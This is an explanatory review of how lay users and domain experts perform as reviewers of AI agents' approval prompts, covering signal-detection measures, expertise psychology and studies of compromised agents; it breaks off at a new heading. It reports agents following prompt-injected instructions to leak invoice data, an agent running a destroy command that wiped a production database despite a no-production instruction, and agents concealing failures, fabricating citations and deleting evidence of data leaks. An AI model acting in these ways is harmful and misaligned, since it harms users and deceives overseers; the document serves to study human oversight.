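# Lay users and domain experts as reviewers of AI agents' consequential actions

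## What reviewers of agent actions judge and how their performance is measured

AI agents carry out tasks by operating software, such as by sending email, editing files, running commands and making payments. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, and many products ask a person to allow or refuse such consequential actions before the agent takes them. This request is an approval prompt, and the person who answers it is the reviewer. A reviewer may be a lay user, who has no professional training in the relevant field, or a domain expert, such as an accountant reviewing a payment or a database engineer reviewing a deletion. Whether experts do better than lay users, as one would expect, depends on what a given prompt requires the reviewer to know and on how researchers count good and bad decisions.

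*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a permission prompt that is hard to judge. In its example, an agent has the job of reconciling invoices from suppliers, and the user allows it to give the company's outside auditor the summary totals but nothing else. The agent reads a vendor's note containing an attacker's hidden instructions and follows them, copying raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent has permission to send files, and the file name is ordinary. Refusal is still the right answer, because the file contains raw invoice rows and the user allowed only summary totals.

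To reach that answer, a reviewer needs to know what the user allowed, exactly what is about to leave, and how the agent's earlier steps connect the two. A conventional prompt covers only what is about to leave, and only partly.

Approval prompts are common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is running. Sixteen let people set boundaries, such as the folders an agent may touch, and 14 let them write rules. These counts come from public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports, so they show which products have prompts but not how often people see them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and four showed frequent prompts at least some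 of the time. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check has replaced most prompts by default in new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. If other vendors follow, reviewers will probably face fewer decisions, and a larger share of those will matter.

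Wang and colleagues found that some products display the raw command, while others ask little more than whether to allow the action. They judged that technical users can work with a raw command and most other people cannot, but they inferred this from the designs and did not test it. Even technical users cannot always tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for "python3 setup.py", a routine command that runs whatever code the script contains, which a programmer cannot see from that line alone. Of the 290 reports analysed in that paper, 31 involved an approval prompt that did not inform the user. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points out that when the agent writes the text of the prompt, the person approves a description that may not match the action.

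### Expert in what?

When the prompt shows the relevant facts, four kinds of knowledge help a reviewer use them. A reviewer who knows the field, such as accounting, medicine or programming, can tell what the action does and whether it is normal. Security knowledge covers how an attacker can exploit an innocent-looking step, for instance by hiding instructions in a vendor's note. The third kind is knowledge of how agents fail, for example that they tend to report work they have not done or drop a restriction halfway through a long task. The fourth is knowledge of what the user wanted.

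In the invoice case, a specialist can lack the knowledge of intent that a lay user has. An accountant knows the difference between invoice rows and totals, and may know why a company would guard its supplier prices. But auditors often ask for invoice-level records, so an accountant who has not seen the user's restriction could think the file is what an auditor should receive. A security engineer would be suspicious of the vendor's note. The person who typed the request may have none of this training but still know the deciding fact, that only totals were to be sent. Nobody has measured how reviewers from different professions perform on this case.

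Wang and colleagues centre their argument on intent. Whether an agent may safely delete all temporary files in a project folder depends on how the user works, which even a better-trained outsider cannot look up. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues had already noted in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) that the company deploying an agent may know the domain better than the user does, but the user sets the goals. A specialist hired to review other people's agents therefore starts at a disadvantage unless the prompt restates the request.

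*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) doesn't require overseers to have a particular profession, only the skills to oversee the system effectively. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight increasingly calls for understanding how models behave and fail.

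Being a programmer does not guarantee an understanding of how agents behave. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding of agent behaviour as partial or absent. One knew the principles of machine learning but could not say what his programming tool was doing "under the hood". At each prompt, developers also have to judge both the consequences of an operation and whether it fits the task they delegated. Programming skill helps mostly with judging the consequences.

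An accident in February 2026 shows that an expert in a field can approve an agent's action without knowing what the agent has done. Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online school for data engineers, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata. He was using an agent with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing everything it manages. After unwanted duplicates appeared, the agent proposed removing them with the command "terraform destroy". This seemed logical to him because Terraform had created the duplicates, so he let the command run. He had not noticed that the agent had meanwhile unpacked an older state file, which listed his live systems. The command therefore deleted the school's production database, including two and a half years of student work.

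In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, the user says that he teaches Terraform. He had also told the agent not to touch production. Because the session ran in a mode that skips permission checks, the agent announced its action without a formal approval prompt, though he could have stopped it. He had the field knowledge and knew exactly what he wanted, but he lacked a fact about the agent's previous steps.

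A study that finds a difference between "experts" and "lay users" has therefore compared people on whichever of these kinds of knowledge its recruitment selected for, and job titles are a rough guide to which kinds those were.

### Catch rate, false alarms, time and calibration

Measures that recur in the research include the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and review time. The catch rate is the share of harmful or faulty actions that a reviewer refuses or corrects. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses. Review time is usually the median number of seconds per decision.

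Calibration is the match between a reviewer's confidence and how often the reviewer is right. A reviewer who claims to be 90% sure of each of 100 decisions and gets 70 of them right is overconfident by 20 points. Many studies instead report a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The overconfident reviewer scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as someone who answers "50%" every time. If the reviewer had said 70% every time, the score would have been 0.21.

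The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, because a reviewer who is right more often tends to score better even if their confidence judgements are no more discerning. Self-reports cannot show calibration without a measure of accuracy. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of practitioners believed they fully understood what their agents do, and 47.7% of those who answered the permissions questions said they read requests carefully. These figures describe confidence or habit, and they cannot be checked against how many bad requests these people let through.

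### Separating sensitivity from the threshold for refusing

A reviewer may have a high catch rate because they are good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, or because they refuse many actions. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, separates these two causes. In this model, each proposal gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of harm, and the reviewer refuses whenever that evidence passes a threshold. Harmful proposals give more evidence on average, but some harmless proposals give more than some harmful ones.

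Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The position of the threshold, called the criterion, is:

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A d′ of zero means the reviewer refuses harmful and harmless actions equally often. A positive c means the reviewer wants strong evidence before refusing. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the same formulas for language models deciding when to act. Both formulas assume that the two distributions have equal spread. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) states this assumption when it applies d′ to people who receive AI advice.

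Papers differ in which response they count as a "hit". *Beyond AI advice* counts accepting correct advice, while *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models act as the overseers, counts rejecting an error, which is the convention used here. Switching conventions leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so readers comparing papers need to know which convention each one uses.

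The values of d′ and c below, for people answering agents' prompts, are calculated from the pooled counts in a study by Hossain and colleagues. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each participant judged 12 proposals, six of them malicious. One group saw a conventional prompt, and another saw the exact details of the action as well. The other two groups saw the user's original restriction and the full history of the agent's steps, one as a chronological log and the other arranged around the consequence of the pending action.

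| Interface | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Median time | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s | 0.210 |
| Exact action details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s | 0.187 |
| Restriction and log by time | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s | 0.164 |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s | 0.143 |

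Sensitivity and readiness to refuse both rise down the table. If the last group had kept the conventional group's threshold for refusing, its d′ of 1.77 would have given a catch rate of about 55%, not 76%. On this model, about a third of the 31-point gain came from telling the cases apart better, and the rest from refusing more readily. Most of the apparent gain in calibration could likewise be a gain in accuracy, which rose from 68.3% to 80.8%. Reviewers who always gave their group's average accuracy as their confidence would have improved their Brier score from about 0.217 to 0.155.

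Only 20 people used each interface, so the estimates are rough. For the two interfaces that presented identical facts, the 95% interval for the difference in unsafe approvals ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The study did not compare experts with lay users, but it shows that the interface alone can change every measure such comparisons rely on.

### Why a catch rate alone cannot rank two groups

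Anthropic reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. This catch rate is a fair measure of how much protection the testers gave against that command, but not of how well they could tell it from harmless prompts, because the report doesn't give the rate at which they refused those. Their d′ would be about 1.2 if they refused 1% of harmless prompts, but zero if they refused 13.6%, since they would then have refused dangerous and harmless prompts at the same rate.

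In explaining its terms, *Beyond Accuracy* mentions the opposite case, a catch rate of 99% with a false-alarm rate of 58%, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. A reviewer with those rates would stop nearly every harmful action and more than half of the legitimate ones. The study also checks whether a model that rejects an error names the requirement that the error violated, a "right-reason hit", because a generally suspicious overseer will reject some errors by accident. Studies of human reviewers can ask for a reason in the same way.

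### A worked example with rare harm

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 5 are harmful, so the base rate is 0.5%. Reviewer A has a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Reviewer B has a catch rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. Both have a d′ of about 1.9.

Reviewer A stops 3 harmful actions and about 50 harmless ones, while Reviewer B stops 2 harmful actions and about 16 harmless ones. They discriminate equally well between harmful and harmless actions and differ only in where they set the threshold for stopping one. Instructing B to be stricter might be enough to make B perform like A. Comparing only their catch rates would make A look like a much better reviewer. If A were a typical security engineer and B a typical lay user, the reported result would be that engineers catch 50% more harmful actions.

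Which of them is preferable depends on costs:

Expected cost per proposal = base rate × (1 − catch rate) × cost of a missed harmful action + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × cost of a needless refusal + review time × cost of the reviewer's time

Compared with B, A prevents one more harmful action and blocks about 34 more harmless ones. If review times are equal, A is the better choice when a missed harmful action does more than about 34 times as much damage as a needless refusal. For example, if a needless refusal wastes $10 of somebody's time, A is better when the harm would exceed about $340. A is clearly better when the risk is a deleted production database, while B is better when it is a misfiled draft.

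Which group is preferable depends on the base rate of harm as much as on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose half of the 1,000 proposals were harmful, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. A would then stop 300 harmful and 25 harmless actions, while B would stop 200 and 8. A would be preferable unless a needless refusal was almost six times as bad as a missed harm. An experiment in which half the cases are harmful can therefore favour the stricter group even if the more lenient one would be better in ordinary use. The arithmetic also assumes that reviewers stay equally sensitive when harm is rare, which research on attention gives reason to doubt.

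Experimenters use so many harmful cases partly because estimates from only a few are imprecise. If a reviewer catches 3 harmful actions out of 5, the measured catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 95%. For a reviewer who catches all 5, d′ cannot be computed because z(100%) is infinite, so researchers apply a small correction to the counts. Few actions are harmful at a realistic base rate, so estimating a catch rate there takes thousands of decisions.

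The choice of harmless cases also affects the result, because a test without any that look alarming would make an overcautious reviewer look better than they are. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes 12 such cases among its 125 agent actions, such as deleting a folder of downloaded code packages that can be downloaded again. It applies a cost table of this sort to the actions to find the lowest-cost threshold at which an automated guard should pass an action to a person. The people in the study are simulated, so it doesn't show how real reviewers perform.

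### Noticing, refusing and repairing

Studies also differ in what they count as catching a problem. Some record whether the reviewer noticed anything odd, some record whether the reviewer refused the action, and others give people an agent's finished work and count the errors they correct. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task in which the relevant cues must be available and the overseer must detect them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs authority, skill, willingness, and an action that still works in the situation.

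Grigorev's accident involved all three outcomes: noticing, refusal and repair. Early on, he noticed that Terraform was going to create about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. He stopped the command, but it had already created some of them. His database was deleted while he was trying to clean up that first mistake. A study would have scored him as successful at noticing and unsuccessful at repair, and his score for refusal would have depended on whether a late stop counted. Recovery took another 24 hours and depended on a copy that Amazon's support staff found on their side.

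A reviewer can notice something wrong and approve anyway, out of haste or because the agent's explanation sounds reasonable. A reviewer can also refuse out of general suspicion, without having understood the problem. When the work is already finished, a false alarm means changing something that was right. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% of practitioners said that they inspect the result once the agent is done. Checking afterwards works for a spreadsheet or code that nobody has used yet. Once the invoice rows have reached the auditor, however, a reviewer who spots the error can report it but cannot take the file back.

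## What psychology predicts about expert reviewers

Years of practice make some professionals far better judges than untrained people but leave others hardly better at all. Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein address this difference in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had run experiments in which intuitive judgement was commonly flawed, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other experts whose quick judgements were good. They agree that a professional's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The work must offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably indicate what is about to happen or what an action will lead to. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback.

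Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not say how. Interviewers identified the cues by asking the nurses about specific cases, and a few of these cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Long-range political forecasting lacks valid cues, and Kahneman and Klein recount the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated specialists did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. An expert reviewer and a lay user should likewise perform about equally if nothing they can see distinguishes a harmful action from a harmless one.

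### Do approvals offer cues and feedback?

Experts can recognize some harmful agent actions by reliable cues. A payment to a bank account that differs from the one on file looks wrong to an accountant, and a delete command aimed at a live database looks wrong to an engineer. Other faults are harder to learn to spot. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents that call tools that don't exist, misstate what a tool returned or write reports that conceal a failure. An accountant knows the mistakes clerks tend to make, such as swapping digits or entering an invoice twice, but an agent could write a flawless ledger entry for an invoice it never opened. Attackers can make harmful actions even harder to spot by choosing wording that looks ordinary to reviewers.

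Feedback is the weaker of the two. If raw invoice rows reach an auditor who should have received only totals, the auditor may not object, and the supplier may never find out. The person who approved the transfer then learns nothing. Reviewers also learn little from refusing an action, because it doesn't happen and nobody discovers whether it would have done harm. But many times a day, they do see work carry on after they approve something.

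The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the term "wicked" for environments in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. His example, which Kahneman and Klein repeat, is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. Approval prompts could be wicked in a milder way. Someone who approves everything at a glance will nearly always be right, and each harmless result strengthens the habit.

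How soon reviewers learn of a mistake varies with the action. A programmer who approves a bad code change may see a test fail within minutes, whereas someone who approves a disclosure of data may not receive a complaint for months. If Kahneman and Klein are right, the same number of years on the job should improve reviewers of code more than reviewers of disclosures.

Kahneman and Klein's closest parallel to an approval prompt is the loan officer. They regard predicting which loans will default as a low-validity task because so few do. They would leave it to an algorithm, partly because people are inconsistent. In a 1970 study, statistical models of 29 clinicians, each built from one clinician's past diagnoses, were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves because the models weighed the evidence the same way every time. But an algorithm needs a measurable outcome, many similar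 cases and stable conditions. Banks record defaults, but much of the harm that agents do goes unrecorded, so the case for replacing a reviewer of agents' actions with an algorithm is weaker than the case for replacing a loan officer.

### Professions with real expertise

Before Kahneman and Klein, Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that psychologists disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds. Decision researchers had mainly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mainly studied people in static domains such as physics. Shanteau found competence among accountants, test pilots, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, among others, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The successful groups tended to judge things that do not change,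 do repetitive tasks and receive feedback.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be expert with "hard" data such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. It matters for agents because one prompt can require both kinds of judgement. A reviewer approving a payment may need to check whether it matches its invoice and whether somebody has manipulated the agent that proposed it. The first check concerns a thing, while the second concerns behaviour and is closer to fraud detection. An accountant's training should help a good deal with checking the invoice but much less with detecting manipulation.

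In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler define expertise partly as superior, reproducible performance, and note that other researchers identify experts by credentials or reputation. People with credentials can still lack some of the skill a task requires.

Expert reviewers may remain confident beyond the limits of their skill. Kahneman and Klein note that financial analysts may judge a firm's commercial prospects well and then feel equally sure whether its shares are underpriced, which is a different problem. Weather forecasters and engineers seem better at declining questions outside their competence, and they work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. In general, though, people feel confident when the information they have is coherent, even if it is flimsy. This is a problem when the agent writes the text of the prompt, because a neat explanation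 could raise a reviewer's confidence without containing any independent evidence.

### How familiarity saves time and lets a fault through

Fire commanders usually considered only one plan, though Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare two. Features of the fire reminded the commanders of earlier fires, which brought a plausible plan to mind. They then imagined carrying it out in the building in front of them. If they foresaw no problems, they went ahead. If they found a flaw, they changed the plan, and they turned to another only if they could not easily fix the flaw. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. It combines fast, automatic recognition with a slow, deliberate mental run-through.

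An approval prompt changes how an expert decides, because the agent has already supplied the plan and the expert only has to recognise it as a normal thing to do in that situation. This saves a lot of time on ordinary actions. A programmer can approve a standard test command at a glance, while a lay user has to work out what it does or guess.

Recognition responds to the features on display, so an expert may judge a harmful command safe because it shares those features with hundreds of safe ones. Kahneman and Klein stress that people have no inner signal that distinguishes a sound intuition from a faulty one, so the expert feels no less sure than usual. The mental run-through could catch the error, but it takes effort and fails if the expert has the wrong facts. When Grigorev let "terraform destroy" go ahead, the command made sense for the state file he believed was loaded.

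Yet he had stopped the same agent earlier, when it began creating far more resources than he expected. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to notice when a case breaks the pattern as one mark of genuine expertise. The same learned patterns can thus lead an expert to notice one fault and miss another, depending on whether the fault shows up in something the expert looks at.

Lay users can also approve actions quickly, even without the patterns that experts recognize. People without skill still have intuitions, which come from shortcuts such as answering an easier question than the one asked. A lay user who cannot tell whether a command is safe may instead judge whether the agent has been helpful so far.

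### Missing what one is not looking for

People who concentrate on one thing can fail to notice something else conspicuous, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013) asked radiologists to search stacks of chest scans for lung nodules, which are small, round and white. The researchers had placed a picture of a gorilla, black and irregular in shape, across five slices of one stack. Only four of the 24 radiologists reported it (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Wolfe, 2016).

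*The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023) reports that none of the untrained viewers in an experiment with radiologists noticed the gorilla. The radiologists did slightly better, though still badly for people who examine scans for a living, so the experiment is poor evidence that training makes people miss things.

Robson and Tangen wondered whether the answer depends on where the unexpected object is. The first gorilla had been near a nodule, a place radiologists inspect. Robson and Tangen hid theirs in features that fingerprint analysts learn to ignore, and tested 40 analysts and 40 novices who were deciding whether pairs of prints matched. Half of each group were shown a large gorilla that spanned nearly the whole print and looked like ridges thickened by heavy pressure. Two of the 20 analysts (10%) and nine of the 20 novices (45%) noticed it. The other half were shown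 a small gorilla near the edge of the print. Six analysts and four novices noticed it, a difference that chance could explain.

The analysts had been careful. They spent an average of 108 seconds on the pair with the gorilla, twice as long as the novices, and judged 93% of pairs correctly over the whole task, compared with 69% for the novices. Their training had taught them to disregard variations in pressure, and the gorilla looked like one. The result is fragile, however, because it depends on counting people who mentioned the gorilla only when asked afterwards. The difference is not significant when only those who mentioned it during the comparison are counted.

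Missing the gorilla also did no harm, because the gorilla had no bearing on the match. But when an expert reviews an action for approval, the part they have learned to skip may be the harmful one. For example, a programmer might study a command but skim the name of the folder it runs in. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* also notes that radiologists who spot one abnormality become less likely to notice others in the same image. Similarly, a reviewer who corrects an obvious error in a batch of proposed changes might approve the rest too easily.

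### When harm is rare

Harmful proposals are presumably uncommon in ordinary use, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also answered that there was no tool much faster when tools were rare.

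People miss even rarer targets more often. In a game about spotting illegal items, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and give two main reasons for it. Searchers give up sooner, so they collect less evidence, which lowers their sensitivity (d′). They also require stronger evidence before they call something a target, which raises their threshold (c). Part of the laboratory effect may be haste, since people can catch such mistakes when they are allowed to correct their last answer.

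*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that professional screeners missed rare targets too. The most realistic test is *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the daily work of 14 breast radiologists, where about 1% of cases then had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

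False positives fell from 27% in the session to 20% in the clinic, though this difference was not significant. These rates give a d′ of about 1.8 in the session and 1.4 in the clinic, while c rises from about −0.3 to 0.2. The stricter threshold alone would have raised misses from 12% to about 23%, and lower sensitivity accounts for the rest of the increase. This split is rough because the session and the clinic differed in more than the number of cancers. In the session, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers.

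Expert knowledge can sometimes offset the tendency to miss rare targets. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013), ten radiologists and ten novices examined lung scans. A harmless kind of lesion appeared in 40% of the images and cancer in 2%. The radiologists missed a smaller share of the cancers than of the harmless lesions, presumably because they knew which ones mattered. The novices missed far more cancers than the radiologists did. Over 2,000 images, practice cut the novices' false alarms from 9% to 2% but did not change their miss rate.

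| Study | Searchers | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues (2005) | Laboratory volunteers | 7% (in 50% of displays) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Evans and colleagues | Breast radiologists | 12% (in 50% of cases) | 30% (in about 1%) |
| Nakashima and colleagues | Novices | 6.7% (in 40% of images) | 11.5% (in 2%) |
| Nakashima and colleagues | Radiologists | 4.3% (in 40% of images) | 1.5% (in 2%) |

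The Japanese study is weaker evidence about daily work than the mammogram study, because its lesions were easy to see, half of all its images contained a lesion of some kind, and its groups were small. Still, it suggests that a database engineer might stay alert to deletions of live data, even if they are rare, because the engineer knows how much damage they would do.

The effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists failed attempts, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the display they had not looked at. Planting extra targets did help. Students searching for a letter T among Ls found more of the rare real Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 planted Ts and pointed each one out afterwards. But when students had to look for two different letters, planting one of them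 mostly helped them find that letter. Similarly, planting errors among approval prompts might mostly help reviewers catch faults that resemble the planted ones.

These experiments all used pictures, and a prompt is usually a few lines of text, so the percentages may not carry over. The reasons behind them probably still apply, since a person can stop reading too early just as easily as they can stop looking too early.

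### Automation bias and the wear on skill

When the work comes from a machine rather than a person, reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposals without enough checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which is a failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they normally do when someone uses an agent to get on with something else. The review found both problems in experts as well as novices. Practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

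That settles whether experts are immune, but not whether they do better than lay users. A simple model separates the two issues. If reviewers approve everything that they don't check, then

catch rate = share of harmful proposals checked × share of faults found when checking

Experts can be better than lay users at finding faults and still catch no more of them if they check less often. Suppose, as an invented example, that an expert finds 80% of faults when checking and a lay user finds 40%. If both check everything, the expert leads by 40 percentage points. If automation bias makes both check only 30% of the time, they catch 24% and 12%, so the expert still catches twice as many but leads by only 12 points. If familiar-looking actions lead the expert to check only 15% of the time while the lay user still checks 30%, both catch 12%.

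Experts' skill may also decline. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are when it fails. With agents, people answer so many prompts that they stop paying attention to them, and they become less familiar with work they no longer do. Experienced developers come to treat an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Experts also rely on AI too much just outside their own field, for example when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

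This is a position paper, and the evidence it cites for declining skill comes from extended use of AI and automation in general. Showing that approving actions has this effect would require a study that follows the same reviewers for months. If the argument is right, experts have more skill to lose than lay users, while newcomers who start out with agents may never build it. Comparisons made now would then overstate the advantage of future experts, because today's specialists mostly learned their trade by doing the work themselves.

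### Predictions for experts and lay users

Expertise should help most when training lets a reviewer see the fault in the prompt, such as an expense posted to the wrong account or a delete command without a filter. It should help least when the action looks routine and the fault is outside what the reviewer inspects, such as when a correctly named file goes to the right auditor but has the wrong contents. Experts could even do worse than lay users on such actions if familiarity leads them to check less.

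Experts should be faster than lay users at reviewing ordinary actions, but they may well be slower on actions they decide to examine, as the fingerprint analysts were. Their confidence should match their accuracy best in work that gives them prompt feedback and worst in related tasks that only feel familiar. Both groups should miss more harmful actions in everyday use than in an experiment where half of the proposed actions are harmful, though experts may be an exception when they face an action they know to be disastrous.

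A fair test needs visible and hidden faults in the same experiment, along with harmless actions of each kind. If experts outperformed lay users by as much on the hidden faults as on the visible ones, that would be evidence against the explanation that experts rely on learned cues. General caution would be a more likely cause, and experts should then also refuse more of the harmless actions.

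## An experiment comparing technical professionals with other users of compromised agents

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with compromised agents and found that technical professionals noticed slightly fewer problems than the other participants. The researchers call this the "expert's paradox". The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the experiment did not measure whether participants would have refused the agents' actions. If the effect is real, though, a company that asks its engineers to approve agents' actions may be choosing the wrong people.

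### How the experiment worked

The researchers built a platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), where participants used agents in realistic settings, such as a working email client and a complete code repository. Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, and most used AI often. Each person received one of three sets of tasks and spent 20 to 25 minutes on it. The instructions gave a role and a goal, such as choosing the best candidate for a job, but did not mention that the agents had been compromised.

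| Set | Participant's task | What the compromised agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generate cover letters | Put an odd spelling in a letter |
| 1 | Choose the best job candidate | Favoured one candidate unfairly |
| 1 | Choose a way to travel | Added $10 to one company's fare |
| 2 | Produce a medical report | Overstated a patient's depression score |
| 2 | Get a suggestion for a software package | Recommended a malicious package |
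| 2 | Assess a candidate's code | Gave a flawed assessment |
| 3 | Book an appointment and a flight | Put private health details in the flight booking |
| 3 | Review and answer emails | Sent personal data to an outsider and deleted the evidence |
| 3 | Answer a question with sources | Made up its citations |

Participants also saw one of three warnings. The weakest was a single message at the start, which only 24% said they had noticed. The second was an icon and a short warning beside every response. The strongest was a dialog that interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing.

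Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. Answers of "yes" and "unsure" both counted as noticing. The researchers also asked what had seemed wrong, and counted a problem as correctly identified only if the answer described how the attack worked.

### Results by profession and warning

Professionals noticed less than other users with each of the three warnings. The gaps and intervals below are calculated from the published rates and group sizes.

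| Warning | All participants | Technical professionals | Others | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% (69 people) | 9.6% (114 people) | −2.8 (−11 to +5) |
| Reminder with each response | 20.0% | 18.4% (29 people) | 21.5% (31 people) | −3.1 (−23 to +17) |
| Interrupting dialog | 25.0% | 22.2% (21 people) | 26.5% (39 people) | −4.3 (−27 to +18) |

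Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it appears to be a share of tasks. No whole number of people out of 69 gives 6.8%, but 14 of the 207 tasks those people did rounds to 6.8%. The other rates also fit whole numbers of tasks. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed something at least once. This suggests that people were more observant than the 8.6% implies, although most still noticed nothing.

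Professionals noticed problems less often than other users in the two tasks about code, which should have suited them best. None of the professionals noticed anything wrong with the malicious package, while 8.1% of the others did. When the task was to assess a candidate's code, 9.1% of professionals and 13.5% of others noticed something wrong.

Stronger warnings helped both groups by about the same amount. The noticing rate was higher with the interrupting dialog than with the notice at the start, by 15.4 percentage points among professionals and 16.9 points among others. Across all participants, it rose from 8.6% to 25.0%, an increase that is unlikely to be chance alone (95% interval of about 5 to 28 points). The type of warning seems to matter more than whether a person works in IT.

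The dialog helped more with some tasks than others. The rate at which participants noticed the attack rose from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for the question with sources, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking, since a letter's format is easier to verify than an itinerary. Expertise might make such checks easier, but the paper does not report these figures by profession. Warnings could also backfire, as participants who missed the attack despite a stronger warning often said they trusted agents more afterwards. Some took the alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them.

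The paper reports two different sets of group sizes, which casts doubt on all its comparisons between warnings. According to the methods section, random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results table lists groups of 183, 60 and 60. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If people changed groups for reasons related to how they behaved, the differences between warnings could partly reflect who ended up in each group.

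### Trust in how the agent works

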